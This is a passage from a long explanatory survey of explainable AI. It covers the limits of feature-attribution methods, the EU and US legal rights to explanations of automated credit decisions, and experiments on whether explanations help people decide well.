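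Two methods can disagree and both be correct. The gradient shows the loan amount as Anna's most important input. SHAP has to compare her with another applicant. If that person earns £10,000 and wants the same £10,000 loan as Anna, SHAP attributes the whole difference in their scores to income and none to the loan. The gradient describes how Anna's score would change if her figures changed slightly, while SHAP describes why her score differs from the other applicant's. A loan officer who sees two bar charts labelled "importance" has no way of knowing that both are correct.

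### What the theorems rule out

The choice of comparison can even hide an input that matters. Suppose SHAP compares Anna with someone who earns £10,000 and wants £30,000. The network gives these scores:

| | Wants £30,000 | Wants £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earns £10,000 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Earns £30,000 | −5.5 | −0.5 (Anna) |

Raising income from £10,000 to £30,000 lowers the score by 1 with the larger loan and raises it by 1 with the smaller loan. These effects average to zero, so SHAP assigns income a contribution of zero. The network would approve Anna's loan if she earned just over £40,000, but she might conclude from the SHAP result that earning more wouldn't help her.

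Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can happen very generally. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- **The shares add up.** Together they equal the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the comparison cases.
- **Separate effects stay separate.** If the model simply adds up one curve for each input, an input's share depends only on its own curve.
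- **The model is flexible.** It comes from a family of models that can behave in one way near the case and in almost any way further off. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- **The comparison reaches further than the question.** The user asks about small changes to an input that varies continuously, and at least some of the comparison cases lie outside that range.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. When all four hold, a person who sees only an input's share can't reliably tell whether raising that input would change the output, or in which direction.

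The proof uses two models. Near Anna, the score rises with income in one and falls in the other. Because the shares also depend on applicants far from Anna, each model can be adjusted there until both give income the same share. No rule for interpreting the shares can then tell the two models apart. In the worst case, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

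A worst-case guarantee may not matter much if real models do better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard data sets, ten networks for each. They took 20 cases, varied one input at a time, and compared the change in the output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. The gradient and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test varied single pixels, which is perhaps unfair to saliency maps, since people look at whole regions.

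The theorem doesn't apply to simple additive formulas like the one Anna's bank used at first. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable even in complicated models. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and running the model many times. The bank can enter a higher income for Anna to find out whether it would help her.

In one study of clinical trials, researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. To find out whether the rule had an effect, the researchers would have had to drop it and recalculate the results.

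*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of closely correlated inputs. Suppose applicants' incomes and credit limits rise and fall together. One model may rely on income, and another that is just as accurate may rely on the credit limit. If the bank retrains and gets the other model, the ranking has to change or it will be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two inputs unranked. A bank whose data contain inputs like these therefore can't promise customers a list of reasons that is faithful, stable and fully ranked. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

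### Whether an explanation can expose a wrong decision

Many legal scholars hoped that explanations would help people challenge decisions. A common argument is that an applicant can check the explanation against common sense. For example, if LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval, the model seems flawed.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what follows from such a conflict. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know who they are, so it sets a minimum probability of repayment. They call a refusal normatively wrong if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically wrong if the applicant's true probability of repaying, given the information the bank uses, was above the bank's minimum.

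They prove that a conflict between LIME and common sense establishes neither, even if common sense is right and LIME fits the model closely. It shows only that some of the model's estimates are wrong for applicants similar to this one. For example, the model may overestimate the chance of repayment for people who want slightly larger loans but be correct about the person it refused. An estimate can also be wrong without changing the decision. If the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, it should refuse an applicant whether the true probability is 60% or 70%.

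Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, looks for conditions that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases, such as "debts above £20,000 mean refusal". If such a rule contradicts a sound reason for lending, at least one similar applicant has received the wrong decision, but it may not be the person complaining. Likewise, when a counterfactual explanation shows that an almost identical applicant would have got the loan, the mistake may be that approval rather than the refusal. Nearly every model makes some errors, so a bank could accept either finding and still stand by its refusal.

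Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should change the bank's mind:

- **Equally good models disagree.** Suppose the bank builds 100 models by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting numbers, and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Whichever decision is right, at least 30 models have got it wrong. A bank that picked one of them at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one.
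- **The data are false.** The applicant shows that an entry is incorrect and that the model would approve the loan with the correct one.
- **The model lacks a decisive fact.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce dated drafts of the essay.

Anna's wrong moving date in the bank's original points formula is a case of false data. A feature attribution could have shown her that she had lost points for her address, but she would have needed an old lease to prove the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a conflict with common sense can be a starting point for a challenge. They want applicants to be able to see their own data and try a limited number of changes on the model. Huang (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

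Their argument is about whether the bank follows its own standards. It doesn't help an applicant who thinks the minimum is too high, or that the bank shouldn't use addresses at all. To object to the use of addresses, an applicant may only need to know which inputs the model uses.

### Finding faults in a model

Developers can use an imperfect explanation better than applicants can, because they can test a suspicion by changing the model. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) finds that methods such as LIME still suit developers much better than end users, who may not understand the technical terms and mathematics in the output.

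The best evidence that LIME helps with debugging comes from a second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, which don't have these headers, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

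A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone who compared the two on the held-back posts would have chosen the wrong one. Online workers with no training in machine learning usually chose the right one after seeing explanations for a few posts. A simpler explanation method also worked well, though LIME did better.

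In another test, workers read LIME's explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds, taking under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were considerably more accurate on the web pages. This is stronger evidence than the husky experiment because it measures how well the corrected model works on new data instead of people's opinions of it.

DARPA's programme produced two more examples, both in Turek's presentation. A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked on poisoned image classifiers, where an attacker has planted a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, that causes wrong labels. Their tool helps a person find possible triggers and add them to other pictures to see whether the labels change. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than automatic detectors.

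Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used explanations to make image labeling more accurate, without showing the explanations to anyone. Their program compares the part of a picture that led to a label with the parts that supported the same label in training, and corrects the label if they don't match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% for birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% for dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% for aircraft.

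Despite these successes, developers do not always use the methods well. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists understood the tools poorly and could not use them effectively for debugging. In the experiments that worked, the fault was easy to recognise once someone saw it, and there was a direct way to confirm it, such as deleting a word and retraining.

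*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defends a modest role for explanations, as one signal among several that developers use to check a model. It also proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would spare developers some confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong. Developers would still have to change the input and run the model again to check whether matching explanations are right.

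## The legal right to an explanation, 2016–2026

In April 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use data about people and took effect in May 2018. Lawyers disagreed for almost nine years about whether the GDPR entitles someone to an explanation when a computer refuses them a loan or a job. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it does.

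The disagreement arose because the regulation deals with automated decisions in several places, and the only one that mentions an explanation isn't binding.

| Provision | What it gives people |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When an organisation obtains their data, it must tell them about any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. |
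| Article 15 | They can ask for the same information at any time, and for a copy of their data. |
| Article 22 | They need not accept a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or they have consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, they can still have a human step in, put their point of view and contest the decision. |
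| Recital 71 | It lists the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". |

A recital is part of the preamble to an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but nobody can enforce a recital by itself.

### Whether the right existed

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the new law would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation has to inform people when it obtains their data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it requires no more. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the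 binding text, but the final law mentions it only in the recital.

Selbst and Powles defended the right later that year. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps that person use other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations are separate. If Anna's bank explains its points formula and gives her a copy of her file, she can work out her own score. This argument is convincing for a points formula but weaker for a large neural network, because Anna would learn very little about her own case from a general description of the network.

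*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that people can use Article 15 after a decision as well as before it. The same words might therefore require more in Article 15 than in Articles 13 and 14. Europe's data protection authorities didn't settle the matter in their guidelines. They told organisations to find simple ways to describe the reasons or criteria behind a decision, and said this need not involve disclosing the full algorithm.

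### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the right existed, but they still thought organisations should explain their decisions. Later in 2017, they and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which an organisation can give without disclosing its model.

To find one, a program searches for an altered version of the applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets a different decision. If x is the real applicant, x′ the altered one, f the model and y′ the output the applicant would have needed, the program looks for the x′ that minimises

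λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large if the model's output for the altered applicant is far from y′. The second measures how much the program has changed the applicant's data. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

Suppose a lender approves a loan when 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt is at least 1, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €5,000 scores

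0.04 × 30 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.7,

and the lender refuses. Several changes would have been enough:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| income rises to €37,500 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| debt falls to €2,000 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 |
| income rises to €33,750 and debt falls to €3,500 | 1.35 − 0.35 = 1 |

Each row gives a true explanation, and the lender chooses which one to send. The instruction to pick the smallest change doesn't remove the choice, because the lender also decides how to measure change. In euros, paying off €3,000 is a smaller change than earning €7,500 more. But the lender might divide each change by how much income or debt typically varies among its customers. If income typically varies by €15,000 and debt by €3,000, the income change becomes 0.5 and the debt change becomes 1, so the income change is smaller. If the lender uses straight-line distance in euros, the nearest approved applicant earns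 about €31,030 and owes about €2,410.

The applicant may be able to pay off €3,000 within a year but have no prospect of a 25% raise. As in Anna's case, an explanation that mentions only income could also keep the applicant from noticing an error, such as a loan in her file that she has already repaid. A lender that wants to avoid disputes has a reason to mention income, since people rarely dispute the figures on their payslips.

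### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues think this conflict of interest makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable for most of the purposes lawmakers have in mind. A company that builds a program for detecting skin cancer wants to give the doctors who use it the most helpful explanation. But a bank that refuses a loan knows the customer may use its explanation to challenge the refusal, so it would rather give one that is hard to challenge.

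The bank can do so without lying because it has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues tested this on a standard set of German credit records with 20 facts about each applicant. With a common black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant.

The bank also chooses the model. For a typical applicant in the same records, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for a model built from boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression, although both models had made the same decision. On a set of breast cancer records, many explanations for a linear model changed only one measurement, but none did for a model built from many decision trees with a similarly low error rate. The bank has just as much freedom with feature attributions, since it can choose the method and the comparison cases.

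An outside examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access no longer needs the bank's explanations, and can test directly whether the model discriminates by running it on cases the examiner chooses.

This is good advice for a regulator with staff and data. It is less useful to a single applicant, who usually can't run the model and may have no other information. Counterfactual explanations also have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can test them by entering the changed figures and seeing whether the decision changes. This makes it risky for the bank to give a false explanation, but the test doesn't show whether the bank picked the least helpful of 100 true ones.

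Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, although they knew of no research testing this. A readable model would not be enough by itself. The lender's formula above is very simple, but a lender that keeps it private can still choose whether to mention income or debt.

### A refused phone contract

The case that settled the dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy enough.

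CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. In October 2019 the court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight, which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score.

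The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so. The city considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the firm had provided nothing further since the ruling. CK then sued the city.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that what the firm had told CK was untrue. According to the score it had sent her, her credit standing was very good, yet its actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought CK needed at least four things:

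- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

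The Court of Justice first had to decide another case, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, in 2023. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, an agency could have said that it only supplied a number, and its client could have said that it didn't know how the agency calculated it.

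On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and what it concluded about them. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that the right to contest a decision can't fully protect people who don't understand the reasons for it, so the information they get under Article 15 must be good enough for them to use their rights under Article 22.

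An organisation must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The word "actually" amounts to a demand for faithfulness, so a plausible account of why someone like CK might be a bad risk would not be enough. If the Vienna court confirms that the firm's assessment differed from the score it sent her, the firm must also explain the difference.

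Sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet the requirement, because most people could not follow either. Giving Anna the weights of a neural network would therefore not be enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

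The Court also held that when an organisation says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this law incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case, and the outcome should not leave the person with no information.

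This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, because an authority that has the formula can check whether the explanation is true. But someone has to take the dispute to that authority. In her dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, CK won her first court ruling in October 2019 and was still waiting for an explanation more than five years later.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. The European Parliament added it fairly late in the negotiations, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe the article as the only provision in the Act that creates an individual right, in the strict sense, for people affected by a decision.

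A person can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system if four conditions hold:

- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for hiring, marking exams, awarding public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance.
- The organisation based its decision on the system's output.
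- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects, which the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

The organisation then has to explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

Article 86 is deliberately broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions. Suppose a loan officer reads an AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan, properly reviews the file and then refuses. Many lawyers thought Article 22 did not cover a decision with this much human involvement, even if the officer tended to defer to the computer. Under Article 86, the bank would have to explain what part the recommendation played. According to a recital, however, Article 86 applies only if the decision rests mainly on the system's output.

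Wendehorst and Dorffner concede that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right. They infer that Article 86 must still add something, and think it covers any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the result. They also argue that a bank can't escape the duty by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor step.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may exist already, but almost nobody can use it yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it falls under the Act's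 general start date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes that the Omnibus left this general date in place.

But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already law. Even if a court agreed, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that bought its scoring program in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86.

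The exemption covers a type of system, not just individual copies. A supplier that sells the first copy of a scoring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to other banks for years without the Act's high-risk rules applying. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. An applicant rejected by an Austrian bank in December 2026 will in practice have to rely on the GDPR.

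### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons. It sets no fixed number, but the CFPB's official commentary discourages giving more than four.

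America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a trade association's guide, quotes the main limits. A lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

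Under these rules, the applicant who scored 0.7 might get a letter that mentions her income and debts. She would not learn how much either would have to change. A counterfactual explanation, of the kind the Court of Justice suggested, would be more useful if she wanted to apply again.

Anna, whose file listed a move she had never made, would have been better off with the American letter. She had lived in the same flat for nine years, so "length of residence" would have puzzled her, and she would probably have asked the bank to check. A counterfactual explanation about her income would have given her no reason to ask.

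The CFPB publishes sample refusal letters with a checklist of common reasons, and a lender that uses them properly has met its duty to give reasons. But when a model uses unusual data, the checklist may not include the true reason. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB told lenders using AI that they may tick only reasons that specifically and accurately identify the principal reasons for the refusal.

The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists it, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* also lists a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The withdrawal removed the official guidance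 on how Regulation B applies to AI, but it did not repeal the duty in the regulation, so a lender that ticks a false reason still breaks the rule.

A later change may matter more to people who want to challenge a refusal. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", with effect from 21 July. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes this and two other changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons.

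The address term that lowered younger people's scores at Anna's bank could be a practice of this kind. An American applicant who reads "length of residence" in a refusal letter can still work out that the lender's formula may disadvantage younger people, but she now has much less chance of challenging it under this law.

### Lawful explanations that don't help

Bordt and colleagues quote Edwards and Veale's warning that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which organisations treat the explanation as a formality and the person who receives it is no better off.

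The ruling in CK's case leaves some room for the lender with the debt formula to answer every request by stating the income that would have been enough. A strict court could require the lender to mention debt as well, because people must be able to tell which of their data the lender used. The applicant would then know to check the debts recorded in her file, which the GDPR gives her a separate right to see. A more lenient court might accept the statement about income, because it is true, short and easy to understand.

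Freiesleben and colleagues proved that even a full explanation may not show that a decision was wrong. If an applicant is refused a loan at an income of €30,000, learning that €37,500 would have been enough helps her plan, but she can't tell from this whether the lender was wrong to refuse her.

Freiesleben and colleagues, and Huang, propose that organisations let people try out changes on the model, but the Court of Justice did not require this. In CK's case, one trial with her own data might have shown whether the system produced the very good score that Dun & Bradstreet sent her or the bad one that lost her the contract.

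## Whether explanations help people decide, 1995–2026

A loan officer who reads a program's recommendation before deciding is supposed to catch its mistakes, and an explanation is supposed to help. In 1995, Ye and Johnson tested whether explanations make advice more acceptable. Later researchers tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

### Agreement and accuracy

In a typical experiment, volunteers judge a series of cases whose answers the researchers know. Some work alone, some see an AI's recommendation for each case, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. A good explanation should reduce overreliance (following wrong recommendations) or underreliance (rejecting right ones).

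Counting how often people agree with the AI measures neither. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications with the help of a program that is right about 80 of them. The officer can only lend or refuse, so rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision.

| The officer sees | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
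| advice only | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| advice with explanation A | 68 | 16 | 84 | 72 |
| advice with explanation B | 78 | 19 | 97 | 79 |

With explanation A, the officer agrees with the program far more often but is right no more often. Explanation B raises accuracy, but only because the officer now follows nearly all of the program's advice. The program alone would get 80 decisions right.

Many published successes looked like explanation B. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected experiments in which explanations had improved people's results, and found that the AI would have done better still by itself. Four of their examples:

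| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotting fake reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| predicting low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, even an explanation with no useful content could raise their accuracy by persuading them to accept the AI's answers. A stricter test uses an AI that is about as accurate as they are, so that blind agreement gains them little.

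### Explanations against confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared explanations with a much simpler aid, the model's estimate of its chance of being right, or confidence score, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). In their first experiment, 72 online workers guessed whether people in a 1994 US census file earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many in ten people with each characteristic earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. For each, they made their own guess, saw information from the model, and then chose whether to use their own answer or the model's. They earned five cents for each correct answer and lost two for each wrong one.

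The workers were right 65% of the time by themselves, and the model 75%. When the model was more than 80% confident, workers who saw its confidence scores switched to its answer more often than those who didn't. Below 80% there was little difference. The scores therefore helped people judge when to rely on the model, but their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so someone who rejected an uncertain answer had no better one to replace it with.

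In the second experiment, some workers saw a SHAP bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They followed confident and unconfident predictions about equally often, as did people who saw only the prediction, although a chart in which no bar stands out could in theory warn the reader that the model is unsure. Seeing the charts didn't improve accuracy either. Each group in this comparison had just nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

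Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for a much larger test. The participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to people's accuracy when working alone in trial runs. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence, and some groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most toward the AI's answer. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments based on a test preparation book. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

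On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answers and confidence scores they reached 89%, which was better than either people or the AI alone. With added highlights to explain the AI's answer, they reached 88%. On the other two tasks, people and AI together also did better than either alone, and adding explanations to the confidence scores again brought no significant improvement.

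The overall averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as explanation A did. On the book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that people became careful after seeing such obvious errors.

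The researchers tried two improvements. When the AI's confidence was low, they highlighted the evidence for both answers instead of one. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but did not reliably find the right answer. The researchers also replaced LIME's highlights with phrases that one of them had picked by hand. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these phrases rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. Their accuracy was not significantly better, so asking users which version they liked would have revealed little about which one worked.

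When the AI picked a wrong answer to a logic question, participants read an argument for it that a researcher had written. None of the arguments for the logic questions were based on how the AI reached its answers. Language models can now write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so this task may be the closest of the three to the advice people get today.

Explaining a wrong answer can make people more likely to accept it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest that this happens because people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations improves.

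### One bedroom and three bathrooms

These experiments used after-the-fact explanations. Rudin's readable models should have an advantage, since users can see exactly how they work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). The 3,800 participants estimated New York City apartment prices with help from a simple additive formula.

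In the first experiment, one group saw a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the weight of each. A second group saw a formula with eight inputs and their weights. Two more groups saw the same inputs but not the weights, and a fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two formulas nearly always gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between the groups came from what people could see of the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

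People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw eight inputs and no weights. Their estimates for ordinary apartments were less accurate as a result, because the model did better on those than the people who adjusted its predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than the same one with a single bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this overvaluation less than people who couldn't, even though the weights gave them what they needed to notice it. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

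Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. Two later experiments support this. In one, participants estimated all the prices before seeing any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a message pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and for them seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage.

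This result is compatible with the experience of Caruana's team, who found the asthma pattern in their pneumonia model by reading its curves. They were searching the model for faults and knew a good deal about hospitals, whereas the participants in the apartment experiments were laypeople who had to judge one case after another. A readable model can help the people who inspect it before a hospital adopts it without helping the doctors who then use it.

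### Making people think first

If people don't engage with explanations, a designer can try to make them. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt snap judgments. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI named the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, estimating how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

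Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three other groups had to do something first:

- **Ask:** they had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- **Decide:** they had to make their own choice, which they could then change.
- **Wait:** they looked at a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

A sixth group worked without the AI. Together, the three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing everything immediately, but people in these groups still sometimes followed a wrong suggestion on meals where they would have done better alone.

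The designs also had drawbacks. People gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance most, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason to avoid them. The designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that forcing people to think also made them less likely to follow correct advice.

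Training can go wrong in the same way. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the AI's answer with ten words highlighted by LIME. Some also practised on eight reviews, where they corrected misleading highlights, said whether the AI was right, and learned what they had missed. The researchers expected this practice to teach people when to rely on the AI.

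Instead, people relied on the AI less overall, but no more appropriately. The researchers think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it, and that some also overestimated themselves. The practice set may have contributed to the underestimation. The AI was wrong on half of its eight reviews, so participants who generalised from them would have expected it to be wrong half the time.

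Zhang's workers and everyone in the hotel experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, much like the "decide" group with the meals, yet the explanations were still not useful to them. Thinking first can stop people from copying an answer, but they may still lack the knowledge to judge whether it is right.

### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks with right and wrong answers. People performed 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary from person to person) better with an AI's advice and an explanation than they did alone, but only 0.09 better than with the advice alone. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, these are gains of about 5 points and 1 point.

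Even 1 point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for instance, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups at random and whether they might have reported only selected results.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to advice |
|---|---|
| low | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
| some concerns | 0.11 |
| high | 0.28 |

Feature attributions gave a gain of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. The Court of Justice favoured something close to a counterfactual explanation in CK's case. Haag's result doesn't contradict the court's view, because it concerns people who use a system to make decisions, while CK wanted to understand a decision about herself.

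Most of the 68 results in Haag's analysis appear to show similar, small effects, so the average near zero probably doesn't come from large benefits in some experiments offsetting large harms in others. When he removed five unusual results, the differences between the rest were mostly no larger than chance would produce. Either explanations rarely help much, or researchers have mostly tested them in similar conditions. In the second case, Haag could still be right that the effect depends heavily on how well an explanation fits the task.

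### The cost of checking

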